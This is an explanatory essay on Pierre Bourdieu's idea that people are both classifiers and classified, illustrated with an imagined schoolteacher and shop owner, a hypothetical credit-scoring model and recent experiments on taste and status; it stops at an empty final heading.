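# Bourdieu on people as both classifiers and classified, and its application to algorithmic classification

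## Bourdieu's basic concepts and what an algorithmic classifier does

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu (1930–2002) argued that people classify one another from a position within the social order, so the way they classify others also shows where they stand. Computers now classify too, putting people or things into categories or ranks. Banks use them to score loan applicants, search engines to label photographs, and advertisers to sort people by likely interests. Researchers who study these systems have borrowed Bourdieu's vocabulary, much of which he developed by asking French people about their furniture, favourite singers and cooking.

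Bourdieu grew up in a remote village in the Pyrenees, where his father was a sharecropper and then the postman. He studied philosophy in Paris. Then the army sent him to Algeria, and according to Wacquant (2006), in *Pierre Bourdieu*, the colonial war he saw there turned him towards anthropology and sociology. His best-known book, *Distinction*, came out in French in 1979 and in English in 1984. It studies taste and rests partly on a questionnaire about clothes, food, films, painting and music that he put to 1,217 people in two rounds, in 1963 and 1967–68 (Bourdieu, 1984). He found that taste was closely linked to education and, after that, to family background, though many art lovers think of it as a gift of nature. He left farmers and farm workers out of the sample because a trial run showed that the questions made no sense for them, and he deliberately oversampled the middle and upper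 classes.

### A schoolteacher and a shop owner

A schoolteacher and a shop owner can earn the same income. *Distinction* also draws on a 1966 survey by the polling company SOFRES, whose figures include almost exactly this pair: secondary-school and university teachers, and "commercial employers", the owners of trading businesses.

| Bourdieu, figures for 1966 | Teachers | Commercial employers |
|---|---|---|
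| Median declared income (francs a year) | 33,000 | 33,000 |
| Did not declare an income | 6% | 24% |
| Own their home | 51% | 70% |
| Own a luxury car | 12% | 33% |
| Take holidays in hotels | 15% | 32% |
| Visit museums | 75% | 52% |
| Read 15 hours a week or more outside work | 21% | 10% |
| Read the newspaper *Le Monde* | 41% | 5% |
| Have no television | 46% | 24% |

The equal incomes are a little suspect. Bourdieu took a refusal to declare income as a sign that a group under-declares it, so the business owners were probably richer than they said. That might explain the cars and the hotels, but it can hardly explain the museums and the newspaper, where the group with less money has the higher figures.

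Bourdieu's explanation is that the two groups hold different kinds of capital, his word for resources that give power. In *Forms of Capital*, he distinguishes three kinds. Economic capital is money and whatever converts directly into it, cultural capital is education, knowledge and taste, and social capital is connections. Elsewhere he adds symbolic capital, the form any of these takes once people recognise it as legitimate. Wacquant's example is the fine moral character people see in rich donors to charity. The kinds differ in how they pass from one person to another. The shop owner can leave the shop to his daughter in a will, but the teacher cannot hand over her education that way, because acquiring cultural capital, like getting a suntan in Bourdieu's comparison, takes time that each person has to spend in person. She can, however, raise her children among books and see them through school.

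Social space is the set of positions that people hold relative to one another. In *What Makes a Social Class?* (1987), Bourdieu gives it three dimensions: how much capital people have in total, how that total divides between kinds of capital (above all economic and cultural), and how both have changed over time. A teacher and a shop owner with roughly equal totals differ on the second dimension, because the teacher's capital is mostly cultural and the shop owner's mostly economic. In *Practical Reason* (1998), Bourdieu notes that among people with less capital overall, primary-school teachers in postwar France leaned left and small merchants leaned right, and that the mix of capital predicted this leaning at least as well as the amount did. The third dimension would separate two teachers with the same salary and degree if one were a professor's daughter and the other a farm labourer's. All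 three dimensions are continuous, and Weininger points out in *Foundations of Pierre Bourdieu’s Class Analysis* that nothing in the space itself marks where one class ends and the next begins.

Habitus is the set of lasting dispositions to perceive, judge and act that a person acquires by living in a particular social position. Through it, that position shapes everyday choices, such as which newspaper to read, without the person having to think about their position. Habitus is more flexible than habit. Weininger gives the example of a musician who improvises over a harmony without first running through the alternatives in her head. Her training limits what she plays but doesn't determine each note. A classically trained player who agrees to perform with a jazz band loses this ease and has to stop and think. Habitus also supplies the categories in which people judge each other. Bourdieu observes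 that the same behaviour can look distinguished to one person, pretentious to another and cheap to a third. The shop owner may see his large car as the proper reward for hard work, while the teacher may see it as showing off.

The value of a given kind of capital depends on where its owner tries to use it. A field is an area of activity with its own stakes and rules, such as art, science or the technology industry, in which people compete for position. Their rank depends mainly on the capital that counts in that field. When the teacher applies to run a school, her degree matters and her savings do not, while the reverse is true when the shop owner bargains with a wholesaler. People also fight over the rules themselves. Wacquant describes how people in dominant positions tend to defend the existing criteria of success, while newcomers have an interest in changing them. Fields also differ in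 their autonomy, which is how well they keep outside standards out. A science loses some of its autonomy when commercial profit becomes the measure of good work.

The last of the five concepts is symbolic power, the power to make others accept a way of dividing up the social world as legitimate. Given the facts about them, the teacher and the shop owner could both be called "middle class", or she could be grouped with the wage-earners and he with the employers. Political parties have reasons to prefer one grouping over the other. Ordinary people also try to change how they are classified. Bourdieu mentions French primary-school teachers, *instituteurs*, who call themselves *enseignants*, a word that can also mean a high-school teacher or a university professor. Getting everyone else to use a flattering word is much harder than using it. In his account, success depends on how much symbolic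 capital the people behind a division have built up and how well the division fits existing differences.

### The dispute Bourdieu wanted to end

Bourdieu developed these concepts to get past a long dispute in the social sciences. Objectivists classify people from the outside, following the rule of Émile Durkheim, a founder of French sociology, that social facts should be treated like objects. They collect data on incomes, diplomas and occupations, build categories from it, and set aside people's own ideas about society as prejudice. An objectivist could work with the table above.

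Subjectivists study how people see the world. They hold that social reality consists of countless acts of interpretation, and that the sociologist's task is to give what Bourdieu calls "an account of accounts". A subjectivist would ask the teacher whom she regards as her equals and what she thinks of people who own boats, rather than consult the table.

Bourdieu thought that each method left out what the other captured. The table omits the arguments over categories, which help decide which groups come to exist. If teachers and shopkeepers think of themselves as one middle class, their society will have different parties and unions than if they do not, even if every income is the same. The interviews omit each person's social position. The teacher and the shop owner formed their views of society under different conditions, and they have unequal means of getting others to adopt them. In the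 1987 lecture, Bourdieu argued that people are both classified and classifiers, and that they classify according to their position in the classifications.

Critics have often found this reconciliation lopsided, since position shapes habitus and habitus seems to shape nearly everything else. Weininger rejects the charge of determinism. He argues that social space has no borders of its own, so the groups that form in it depend on where people actually draw lines, which can't be predicted from positions alone. This is a good defence of Bourdieu's account of groups but a weaker one of his account of individuals, since the shop owner's taste in cars is still just as closely tied to his position.

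### How an algorithmic classifier works

An algorithmic classifier is a computer system that takes data about a case and returns a label, a score or a rank. People make several decisions before it returns anything. Suppose that the teacher and the shop owner both apply for a loan. (All the numbers that follow are invented.)

The lender begins by choosing categories. To separate good borrowers from bad ones, it has to define "bad", perhaps as missing three monthly payments in a row. Another lender might also include customers who repay so early that the loan earns no interest, and would therefore classify some of the same people differently.

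Next the lender needs labelled examples. It takes 10,000 old loans and marks each one good or bad under its definition. These records cover only people it lent to, so they don't show how rejected applicants would have handled a loan. In other systems, people label the examples using their own judgement, as when paid workers look at photographs and type in what they see.

Training is the search for a rule that predicts the label from the application form. The program repeatedly makes predictions, compares them with the known outcomes and adjusts its weights to reduce the error. Suppose the resulting rule starts everyone at 500 points, adds 8 for each year in the present job or business, adds 40 for owning a home, and subtracts 35 for living off one's own business. That last number can arise without anyone at the lender having an opinion about shop owners, as long as business owners in the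 old records defaulted more often than otherwise similar borrowers.

The teacher has ten years in her job and rents her flat, so the rule gives her a score of 500 + 80 = 580. The shop owner has nine years in business and owns his home, and his score is 500 + 72 + 40 − 35 = 577. On this lender's scale, a score of 580 means odds of 19 to 1 that the borrower repays, and every additional 50 points double the odds. The estimated chance of default is therefore 5.0% for the teacher and 5.2% for the shop owner.

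A lender needs a threshold to turn a score into a decision, and this lender sets its threshold at 580, based on its own accounts. A default costs it 1,900 francs and a repaid loan earns it 100, so it needs 19 repaid loans to make up for each default. At that threshold, the teacher gets her loan and the shop owner does not. If a default cost 1,800 francs instead, the break-even odds would be 18 to 1, the threshold would drop to about 576, and both would get loans, though nothing about either of them would have changed. Bourdieu noticed the same effect in competitive examinations. In *Forms of Capital*, he writes that an exam turns a continuum of tiny differences in performance into a sharp and lasting difference between the last candidate who passes and the first who fails.

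As a result, the shop owner may do without new stock or borrow elsewhere at a higher rate. The lender could instead have arranged for the same 577 points to lead to a more expensive loan or a conversation with a member of staff.

Some newer systems shorten the sequence. An operator can write a set of categories into an instruction to a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text, and get labels back without collecting examples for the task. The model relies on its earlier training instead. The operator still chooses the categories and decides what happens to the people in them.

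Labelling, scoring and profiling produce different kinds of output that are easy to confuse. Labelling assigns a case to a named category, such as "self-employed" for an applicant or "suit" for a photograph. Scoring places the case on a numerical scale, like the 577 points. Profiling gathers many pieces of data about one person and infers more from them. For example, an advertiser who knows the shop owner's address, purchases and reading might classify him as a likely buyer of a luxury car. Some wrong labels are obvious to anyone who looks at the photograph. The shop owner would find it harder to dispute a 5.2% chance of default, because repaying one loan in full is compatible with almost any estimate. He may never learn that the advertiser's profile exists.

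In Bourdieu's account, there are people on both sides of every judgement. A teacher who finds a shop owner showy reveals something about her own upbringing, and he can judge her in turn as a snob. It is unclear whether this account still holds when a machine does the classifying. A loan model has no upbringing, income or social position to defend, but the people who chose its categories, supplied its examples and set its threshold do have social positions.

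The shop owner cannot score the lender in return, or at least not in a way that affects the lender's finances. Bourdieu never assumed that people had equal power in such contests, but he did assume that everyone, including sociologists, had a place in the social space he described. Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya, who cite the 1987 lecture, examined whether the people who own the classifiers are also classified by running photographs of technology executives through Google's image search.

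## How the act of classifying places the person who classifies

Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya cite a lecture that Bourdieu gave at the University of Chicago in April 1987. The symposium's question was whether class is a tool of analysis or a category that ordinary people use. Bourdieu thought the question misleading, because the people sociologists study already have knowledge of society and use it to classify one another. He described agents, his word for people who act, as "both classified and classifiers", but added that "they classify according to (or depending upon) their position within classifications".

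The argument depends mostly on the qualification that judgements vary with the judge's position. If people judged at random, everyone would still judge and be judged, but a listener couldn't infer anything about the judge from the judgement. Bourdieu had made the same point in the introduction to *Distinction*: "Taste classifies, and it classifies the classifier." When people separate the beautiful from the ugly or the distinguished from the vulgar, he wrote, they express or betray their own position. The word "betray" implies that they can do this unintentionally.

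In the lecture, Bourdieu explained the idea by taking the phrase "point of view" literally. A point of view is a partial and personal view, which subjectivists study. It is also a view from a point, which an objectivist can locate with data on incomes and diplomas. Two people who sketch the same church from the north and from the west will produce different drawings. Neither drawing is wrong, and a third person could use either to work out where the artist stood.

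In *Classes and Classifications* (1979), the conclusion of *Distinction*, Bourdieu says that people's interest in noticing a feature always depends at least partly on what they gain by noticing it. His example is the insult that begins "You're just a ...", which reduces someone to a single property that suits the speaker. Sketching a church is therefore an imperfect comparison, since the person drawing it usually has nothing to gain from leaving out the tower.

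### One remark at a committee meeting

Together, the two texts describe a loop through which a judgement places the judge, although Bourdieu did not number its steps. Living under the conditions that come with a position forms a habitus, which produces judgements of other people. Others read those judgements, and their reading confirms or changes the judge's position.

Suppose that the schoolteacher and the shop owner both sit on a committee that plans a school's summer fête. (The scene is imaginary.)

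Their positions came with different conditions. She spent about twenty years as a pupil and student, earning marks for telling one composer from another, and now draws a salary whether or not anyone enjoys her lessons. He has spent his working life behind a counter and loses money if customers dislike the stock he orders. Bourdieu argues that people in neighbouring positions live under similar conditions and so are very likely to develop similar dispositions, at least if they reached those positions by similar routes.

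As a result, the teacher listens for how a piece of music is put together, while the shop owner watches whether the crowd is having a good time. Bourdieu drew a similar contrast, mainly between educated audiences, who attended to form, and working-class audiences, who expected a picture or a play to serve some purpose. He writes that the schemes of the habitus work "below the level of consciousness and language".

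The shop owner proposes a covers band with a light show. The teacher says that sounds a bit vulgar and suggests a jazz trio. She has classified the band and, by implication, the people who like it, including the shop owner.

The others at the table interpret her remark differently. A doctor on the committee takes her for a cultivated woman, and the shop owner takes her for a snob. The school caretaker, who was looking forward to the band, concludes that his opinion isn't wanted and keeps quiet. All three know roughly what sort of person calls a band vulgar. Their reactions place them in turn. If the shop owner mutters something about snobs, the doctor will form an opinion about what sort of person says that.

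The teacher may expect some of this. Bourdieu holds that people must be aware that their choices classify them, because they judge others by much the same schemes. If she needs the shop owner's vote, she might say that the band sounds fun but could annoy the neighbours.

Some weeks later the doctor invites her to join the board of the local concert society, where she meets a headmaster who is looking for a deputy. The shop owner decides not to pay for the new library shelves. She has gained connections among people with degrees and lost one among people with businesses, so her position has shifted a little further toward the side where she started. Bourdieu traces friendship, love and the choice of new members for a group to this kind of attraction and dislike between habitus. People who resemble each other tend to get together and then grow more alike, so he expected the loop mostly to confirm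 positions.

The teacher's remark can also work against her. Suppose the doctor grew up with a piano in the house and finds her explanation of the trio's harmonies tiresome. Bourdieu observed that even schools tend to dismiss knowledge acquired at school as pedantic, and to favour the ease of those who picked up their culture at home. The remark then shows the doctor how the teacher acquired her taste, and she gets no invitation.

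### Why distant groups look alike

A teacher can tell primary-school teachers, secondary-school teachers and university lecturers apart, and she knows which of them would resent being confused with the others, but she sees shopkeepers as a single group. A shop owner can distinguish a wholesaler, a franchise holder and a man who inherited his premises, but he thinks of all teachers as people with long holidays.

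People know less about distant parts of social space, so they lump more of the people there together. Bourdieu compares this to how someone from the city distinguishes fewer kinds of trees than someone from the country. People also classify for practical purposes, so they make only the distinctions they need. A teacher has to know which colleagues could recommend her for a post, but she can buy bread with a much rougher idea of shopkeepers.

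People also rarely use a list of criteria to place someone. Bourdieu likens them to connoisseurs, who assign a painting to a school because it resembles a typical work of that school. People likewise compare a stranger with a typical figure they already know. If the teacher knows only one shop owner well, his light show may influence how she pictures other shop owners.

When researchers ask people how many classes there are and where the boundaries lie, the answers differ, and some sociologists used this as evidence that classes don't exist. Bourdieu replied that some disagreement is to be expected, because how people see the classification depends on their position in it. He also noted that people can apply a pair of terms like "rich" and "poor" at any level, since almost everyone is richer than someone and poorer than someone else. A census avoids some of this variation by fixing one set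 of boundaries for everybody, though somebody has to decide where to put them.

Bourdieu thought that everyone in a society learns the same basic pairs of adjectives, such as high and low, fine and coarse, or light and heavy, but that people use them to different ends. Critics writing for business-class audiences praised the light touch of popular Parisian comedies and called intellectual theatre laborious. Intellectual critics used the same opposition but reversed the values, treating light as frivolous and heavy as profound. Working-class people described themselves as strong, meaning muscular and courageous. People in higher classes agreed that workers were strong but took this to mean brute force, and claimed strength of mind for themselves.

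### Applying the verdict to oneself

Bourdieu explains silences like the caretaker's, which nobody ordered, through a "sense of one's place", a phrase he takes from the sociologist Erving Goffman. The caretaker has learned from years of school reports, job interviews and encounters with shop assistants what usually happens to people like him. He adjusts his hopes to his chances. Eventually he thinks "that's not for the likes of us" and turns down what he would probably not have been offered.

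By then he may no longer notice a barrier. If the concert society sent him a free ticket, he might truthfully say that he isn't interested in that sort of music. This is what Bourdieu means when he writes that a sense of limits involves forgetting the limits. The limits also affect how people carry themselves. A person who feels entitled to attention speaks slowly and takes up room, while someone without that feeling hurries through a sentence and sits near the door. Others may attribute the difference to personality and call the first person confident and the second shy.

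Bourdieu gives two reasons why the caretaker would use categories that rank him low. People acquire their categories from the society they grow up in, so its order comes to look natural. Those at the top also promote a picture of society that justifies their advantages. But Bourdieu thought that people with little capital still have a practical knowledge of how society works, so they are not simply deceived. A political movement can build on this knowledge by giving them words for it.

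*Who Feels Looked Down Upon?* (Atkinson, 2026) used data on 2,514 people in the United States, collected in 2017–18, to study who thinks that others would look down on their tastes and interests. People's total economic and cultural capital was key to predicting their answers, alongside age, gender and parental status. The mix of capital mattered less, although it helped to separate those who gave a neutral answer from the rest. This supports Bourdieu insofar as the feeling depends on social position. But people can expect contempt without agreeing with it. For example, a caretaker could be sure that a teacher despises his music and think she is foolish to do so.

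A Swedish survey of 2,003 people, reported in *Symbolic Violence and the Social Space* (Lindell, 2022), fits Bourdieu's theory less well. People in lower social positions did not hold the low opinion of their own lifestyles that the theory attributes to them. Those who most expected others to look down on them belonged to the cultural middle class, perhaps because they care more about cultural rankings and know better where they fall short.

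A defender of Bourdieu could answer that people who have forgotten the limits won't report them in a questionnaire. That may be true, but it makes the claim hard to test by asking people. Observing what they do when a barrier disappears would be more informative. If a selective school abolished its fees, for example, researchers could check whether children with the same marks but different backgrounds applied at the same rate.

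### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"Taste classifies, and it classifies the classifier" sounds like one idea, but the argument contains three claims, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | At the committee meeting | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Tastes mark their holder | Liking the covers band places the shop owner | Vary the tastes in a description of a person and see whether observers place that person differently |
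| Judging others marks the judge | Saying "vulgar" places the teacher | Hold a person's own tastes fixed, vary what that person says about other people's tastes, and see whether observers place the speaker differently |
| Position shapes the judgement | The teacher and the shop owner disagree about the band | Show the same tastes to judges in different positions or, better, follow judges whose positions change |

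The claims need not be true together. If everyone judged by exactly the same standard, tastes could still mark the people who hold them, but a judgement would reveal nothing about the judge. Position might also shape judgements without anyone noticing the pattern. The teacher's remark places her correctly only if her position influences what she says and her listeners have some idea how.

In *Dissecting Taste Distinction*, Larsen and Jæger (2026) used an experiment in Denmark to test whether a person's tastes mark their place in society. They first asked 2,998 people whether they associated each of 60 tastes with the top or the bottom of society. From the answers, they chose 36 tastes with high, medium or low standing, which they call legitimacy. For example, opera, caviar and golf ranked high, and heavy metal, chicken nuggets and boxing ranked low.

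In October 2023 the researchers showed descriptions of fictional 38-year-olds to 5,162 adults, whom a survey company had recruited to match the Danish population in age, gender, education and region. Each description gave one taste in each of six areas: music, food, performing arts, leisure, sport and literature. It also gave a name, an occupation, the father's occupation and a place of residence. The researchers varied all of these at random, so an opera lover could be a lawyer or a cleaner. Each participant saw three pairs of people and rated every person on five scales from 1 to 11.

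| Larsen and Jæger, ratings from 1 to 11 | Effect of one more high-ranking taste | Six such tastes instead of none, if the effects add up |
|---|---|---|
| Place in society | +0.06 | +0.36 |
| Makes a lot of money | +0.04 | +0.24 |
| Respected by others | +0.07 | +0.42 |
| Cultured | +0.14 | +0.84 |
| Fun to talk to at a party | −0.04 | −0.24 |

Tastes affect how others see a person, but they have little effect on perceived rank. In Larsen and Jæger's study, occupation accounted for more than 90% of the explained variation in perceived place in society, earnings and respect. Tastes mattered far more for whether someone seemed cultured (31% of the explained variation) or fun at a party (38%).

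Some areas of taste also mattered more than others. Bourdieu wrote in *Distinction* that nothing classifies people more infallibly than their taste in music. In the Danish experiment, preferring opera or classical music to heavy metal or rap raised a person's perceived place in society by 0.07 points, while preferring caviar or oysters to nuggets or cheeseburgers raised it by 0.26. Musical taste had no effect on perceived earnings. Larsen and Jæger suggest that food gives an impression of wealth, whereas anyone can now stream an opera.

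Consistent with this result, Gladstone and Bellezza (2025) argue that taking part in highbrow culture depends mainly on knowledge and connections, and less on money. If so, an observer who hears that someone likes opera would be right to infer more about that person's education than about their salary.

These are probably low estimates of how much tastes matter in daily life. The participants already knew each person's occupation, but people who meet a stranger often have to guess it, partly from tastes. A list on a screen also leaves out accent, clothes and the way a person talks about an opera. The experiment measured only impressions, but a field experiment by Thomas (2018), described in the review *Culture and Inequality*, gives evidence that such impressions have consequences. Thomas put highbrow or lowbrow interests on otherwise comparable résumés and sent them to American employers.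 Women with highbrow interests got more callbacks than women with lowbrow ones.

Findings conflict on whether a classifier's social position shapes their judgement. Larsen and Jæger found that the effect of a person's tastes on how others rated them did not vary systematically with the raters' social status, background or own tastes. Danes who liked heavy metal apparently drew much the same conclusions about an opera lover as Danes who liked opera did.

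Nichols (2023) found the opposite in the United States, in experiments summarised in *Culture and Inequality*. She asked graduates to assess fictional university applicants. Highbrow activities, such as playing in an orchestra, made graduates of elite universities more likely to recommend admission, but did not affect the recommendations of other graduates. Information about applicants' finances, such as their parents' jobs or a request for financial aid, did not by itself divide the two groups in this way.

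The two results may be compatible, because the researchers asked different questions. Most of the Danish questions were about a person's standing in society or in the eyes of others. A heavy-metal fan can know that opera ranks higher without thinking any better of people who like it. Nichols asked the graduates what they themselves would do. Bourdieu thought that people share a ranking of tastes but take different attitudes towards it, so his theory predicts agreement in the first case and differences in the second. The party question fits this explanation less well, because it is close to a question about whether the participants would enjoy someone's company, yet their own position made no systematic difference to their answers.

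Other American research is closer to Nichols. The USC Schaeffer Center's *Are We All Snobs?* reports an experiment with social-media profiles in which members of the elite consistently favoured their own tastes. Rivera (2012), also reviewed in *Culture and Inequality*, examined hiring at investment banks, consultancies and law firms. Interviewers looked for "cultural fit", which often meant shared hobbies, and tended to define merit by qualities they had themselves. This resembles the committee meeting, but with a well-paid job at stake. Neither Nichols nor Rivera could assign people to social positions at random. Elite graduates differ from other graduates in upbringing, friends and work, and any of these might explain why they are impressed by an orchestra.

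The claim that judging others places the judge socially is the most distinctive part of Bourdieu's formula, and it has the least direct evidence. Larsen and Jæger, Thomas and Nichols all varied what a fictional person likes or does, but not what that person says about other people's tastes. An experiment could easily test the effect of such remarks. Participants could read about a schoolteacher who likes jazz and who, in different versions, calls a covers band vulgar, calls it great fun or says nothing about it. They would then guess her social position and education.

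The nearest evidence comes from people who avoid judging aloud. In interviews by Jarness and Friedman (2017), also covered in *Culture and Inequality*, privileged people presented themselves as tolerant, with phrases like "who am I to judge?". When questioned further, many expressed strong distaste for fast food or certain kinds of music. They seem to have expected open disdain to count against them. Van den Haak and Wilterdink (2019) found similar contradictions in interviews with 90 Dutch people, some of whom looked down on a taste and then objected to the idea of low culture. In the experiment that the USC Schaeffer Center reports, many participants left comments objecting to being asked to judge a person's goodness from a profile.

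This suggests that people believe a judgement reflects on the person who makes it. It doesn't show that listeners can correctly infer the speaker's social position, or even that they try to. They may conclude only that the speaker is unkind, and people in any social position can be unkind.

### Is the teacher free to like the covers band?

If position forms the habitus and the habitus produces judgements, the teacher seems to have had no real choice in calling the band vulgar. Weininger's defence is of little help to her because it concerned groups. Some of Bourdieu's own sentences in the conclusion of *Distinction* also suggest that people have little choice. He quotes the philosopher Leibniz's remark that "we are automatons in three-quarters of what we do", and he describes dominated people as "consenting to be what they have to be".

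In the same chapter, though, Bourdieu writes that people respond to the invitations and threats of a world whose meaning they have helped to produce, rather than mechanically to their conditions. In the lecture, he adds that the links between position and taste are only probable. Just as animals with feathers are more likely to have wings than animals with fur, people with a perfect command of their language are more likely to visit museums than people without it. The theory therefore allows for a teacher who loves covers bands, though she would be unusual.

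People who know these links can also exploit them. Bourdieu mentions the intellectual whose cheap car, a Volkswagen Beetle, does not indicate a low social position. He also notes that bishops and intellectuals tend to understate their social origins, while other groups exaggerate theirs. Such manoeuvres work best in the middle of social space, where position and behaviour are most loosely connected. A teacher and a small shop owner are both somewhere near the middle.

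This answers the charge that the theory leaves no room for choice, but some people have more room than others. The Beetle makes its driver look unpretentious because his friends assume he could have bought something grander. If the caretaker drove one, most people would see a cheap car. To bluff successfully, a person has to know what each choice usually signals, and in Bourdieu's account that knowledge depends on upbringing and education. His general statements cannot settle how far a person's background determines their choices.

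### Elites who like everything

In 1996 the American sociologists Richard Peterson and Roger Kern drew attention to high-status people who enjoyed popular culture as well as the fine arts, whom they called omnivores. Many sociologists thought this refuted Bourdieu. If lawyers listen to rap as well as opera, a taste for rap no longer marks anyone as lower class, and refusing to look down on it no longer reveals much about a person either.

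Bourdieu's defenders reply that broad taste has itself become a mark of status. *Culture and Inequality* credits the central idea, "conspicuous openness to diversity", to the Canadian sociologist Michèle Ollivier. Moving easily between many kinds of culture takes knowledge and practice, and some people have had far more opportunity to gain both. Koppman (2016) found that American advertising agencies treated wide-ranging tastes as evidence of creative potential when hiring. Those they favoured came disproportionately from middle-class homes, where parents had enrolled them in music lessons and sports as children.

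The openness also has limits. Omnivores still tend to reject what they regard as mass-produced, such as romance novels and reality television. Goldberg, Hannan and Kovács (2016) found that many people with varied tastes disliked works that mixed genres. These people wanted good examples of many categories, and someone who shows off a command of many categories needs them to stay distinct. Childress and colleagues (2021) argued that high-status people are open about genres but selective about the artists within them, so a lawyer may say that she likes rap and then name only rappers whom critics admire.

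*Culture and Inequality* treats the dispute as largely settled in Bourdieu's favor, which is too generous. The replies preserve the idea that taste marks its holder, but they change which tastes do so. If contempt for rap and enthusiasm for rap can both indicate a high position, it is unclear what finding would count against the theory. The review also acknowledges that this research has mostly studied middle-class and upper-middle-class people and has largely left out the working class, so it is hard to know how distinctive the elite's openness is. In Bristol interviews that Atkinson published in 2011, people of every social standing described their tastes as varied or eclectic. He traced those tastes back to the interviewees' class backgrounds, which supports Bourdieu, but his interviews also suggest that merely claiming to like a bit of everything does not indicate a person's social position.

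The account by Childress and colleagues can at least be tested. Larsen and Jæger's descriptions mentioned rap and opera but named no rapper or composer. If elites now distinguish themselves by their choice of artists, naming the artists should produce larger differences in the status observers attribute to fans, at least when the observers recognise the names.

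## How some classifications become official

When the schoolteacher called the covers band vulgar, the shop owner could call her a snob in return, and nobody had to accept either judgement. Suppose she also teaches his son and writes "vulgar" in the margin of the boy's essay. The shop owner can still call her a snob, but no school will record his opinion, while her judgement helps determine the boy's marks and therefore where he studies next.

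In *The Social Space and the Genesis of Groups*, Bourdieu (1985) placed such acts of naming between two extremes. One is the insult, by which a person tries to impose a point of view and risks being insulted back. The other is official nomination, as when a state awards a diploma or a professional title. The official who signs a medical degree speaks for everyone, so the doctor doesn't have to prove to each new patient that she is qualified. Most naming falls between the two, and people fight over which categories count, where their boundaries lie and who may apply them. Such a conflict is called a classification struggle. Bourdieu pointed out that the Greek verb behind the word "category" meant to accuse someone in public.

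### What makes a classification stick

When Robespierre declared "I am the people" during the French Revolution, many of his listeners took him seriously because he had symbolic capital, the recognition that a group has already given a speaker. Most people would think a man without it mad if he announced that he was the nation. In traditional Kabylia, a region of Algeria, poets had enough symbolic capital to tell people what was happening to them in a crisis, and this made some of them warlords or ambassadors. People usually earn such recognition by meeting existing standards. Bourdieu observed that those best placed to change the categories therefore seldom want to change them, since they are mostly people the categories favour.

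A classification also has to fit something that already exists. In the 1987 lecture, Bourdieu borrowed a comparison with constellations from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A constellation begins to exist only when someone picks out a figure among stars that were already there. Bourdieu expected groups of people with similar amounts and kinds of capital to hold together better than groups of people whose capital differs widely, which tend to split over money and education. This is only a tendency, since an international crisis can unite workers and their bosses around their shared nationality.

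As with the teacher and the shop owner, several divisions can fit the same facts. The French *cadres*, who include engineers and executives, stand between employers and workers. Politicians can call them victims of exploitation if they want them as allies, or servants of capital if they don't. Neither description is absurd, so we can't choose between them on the facts alone.

Institutions often make classifications official. Max Weber defined the state by its monopoly of legitimate physical violence, and Bourdieu added a monopoly of legitimate symbolic violence. By this he meant imposing categories that even the people ranked lowest in them accept as legitimate. His example is INSEE, the French national statistics office, whose list of occupations has almost legal force when employers and employees bargain. Two people can do the same work for different pay because one has the title of a permanent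 post and the other is a temporary replacement. A title can also keep its value after the work it describes has changed.

This gives people good reason to fight over names. Bourdieu mentions potters who call themselves art craftsmen, and physiotherapists, whose new title was supposed to separate them from masseurs and bring them closer to doctors. Some people turn down better pay to keep a more prestigious title.

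An official boundary preserves the result of an earlier struggle over where to draw it. The humorist Alphonse Allais wrote about a father who stops a train at the exact moment his child turns three and needs a ticket. The story is funny because the child is no different a moment later. The age limit reflects who had secured cheap fares when the railway set it.

Official categories can also pass from one group to another. Bourdieu takes an example from the historian Georges Duby, the medieval division of society into three orders: those who pray, those who fight and those who work. Bishops devised it and used it against heretics, monks and knights. The aristocracy then used it against the bishops and the king. Finally, the king adopted it and assigned each order its place. The bishops and nobles had been classifying themselves and their rivals, whereas the king claimed to stand outside the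 competition.

Authority, fit and institutional backing can partly make up for one another. A 30-kilo baggage limit, another of Bourdieu's examples, matches almost no real difference, since a 31-kilo bag is hardly different from a 30-kilo one. Staff can still enforce the limit by refusing heavier bags, whether or not passengers believe in it. A category meant to make people strike or vote together needs their belief, which is hard to produce through enforcement.

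### From a class on paper to a group that acts

Bourdieu's main example of such a category is the working class. Suppose a sociologist sorts the population by capital and finds many people with little money and schooling who do manual work for wages. This is a class on paper, a group that an analyst defines by its members' similar positions, whether or not they see themselves as a group. Bourdieu compares it to a zoologist's classification. It helps predict what the members will do, including whom they will marry and which clubs they will join. He also calls it a "probable class", because someone who wanted to organise these people would meet fewer obstacles than with any other set of people.

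Bourdieu accused Marxists of treating the probable class as a real one. Some expected workers to unite automatically as conditions matured, while others expected a party to awaken workers to their true interests. Both left out the political work of uniting people into a class, which can fail. A railway worker may think of himself mainly as a Catholic, a Breton or a rival of the men in the next depot, and people in neighbouring positions often compete for the same jobs.

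Making a classification official starts with naming a group. Miners and weavers had low wages long before anyone called them the working class, but the name let a miner see a pay cut at a distant mill as an attack on people like him. In the lecture, Bourdieu credits social scientists, starting with Marx, with helping to turn an analyst's category into one that ordinary people use. He found it ironic that Marxist theory had changed how people see society more than any other social theory had, yet had no good account of how a theory could do that.

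Workers rarely had the time or training to produce such theories, so intellectuals supplied most of the words. Bourdieu explained this alliance between workers and intellectuals by their similar positions. Writers and teachers rank below business owners within the elite, much as workers rank below employers in society as a whole. He thought the alliance always involved some misunderstanding, because people in similar positions can still have different living conditions.

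Next, someone has to speak for the group. A union leader who says that the workers will not accept an offer takes for granted that "the workers" are a body with a will, and an employer who negotiates accepts this too. Medieval church lawyers described the way one person can become a whole group with a pun, the *mysterium* of *ministerium*, or the mystery of ministry. Offices, acronyms, flags and demonstrations give the group a visible form between speeches.

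Finally, the members have to recognise themselves in the spokesperson, and by doing so they recognise themselves as members. This makes the process circular. The leader's power comes from the group, but the group can act as one only because the leader speaks for it. Bourdieu thought this put people with little individual power at a disadvantage. They could be heard only by letting an organisation speak for them, and its leaders also had rivals to beat and careers to protect. Privileged people can join a select club or a board of directors, where each member still speaks for themselves.

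In the lecture, Bourdieu says that a collective exists "if and only if" somebody can credibly claim to be it. That seems too strong, since workers sometimes walk out before anyone has claimed to represent them. He could answer that whoever first shouted "let's go" was briefly their spokesperson, but then almost any joint action would count as proof of the theory. His account works better for groups that last, because a group that outlasts its founders probably does need a name and an office.

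### A philosophy teacher's comments

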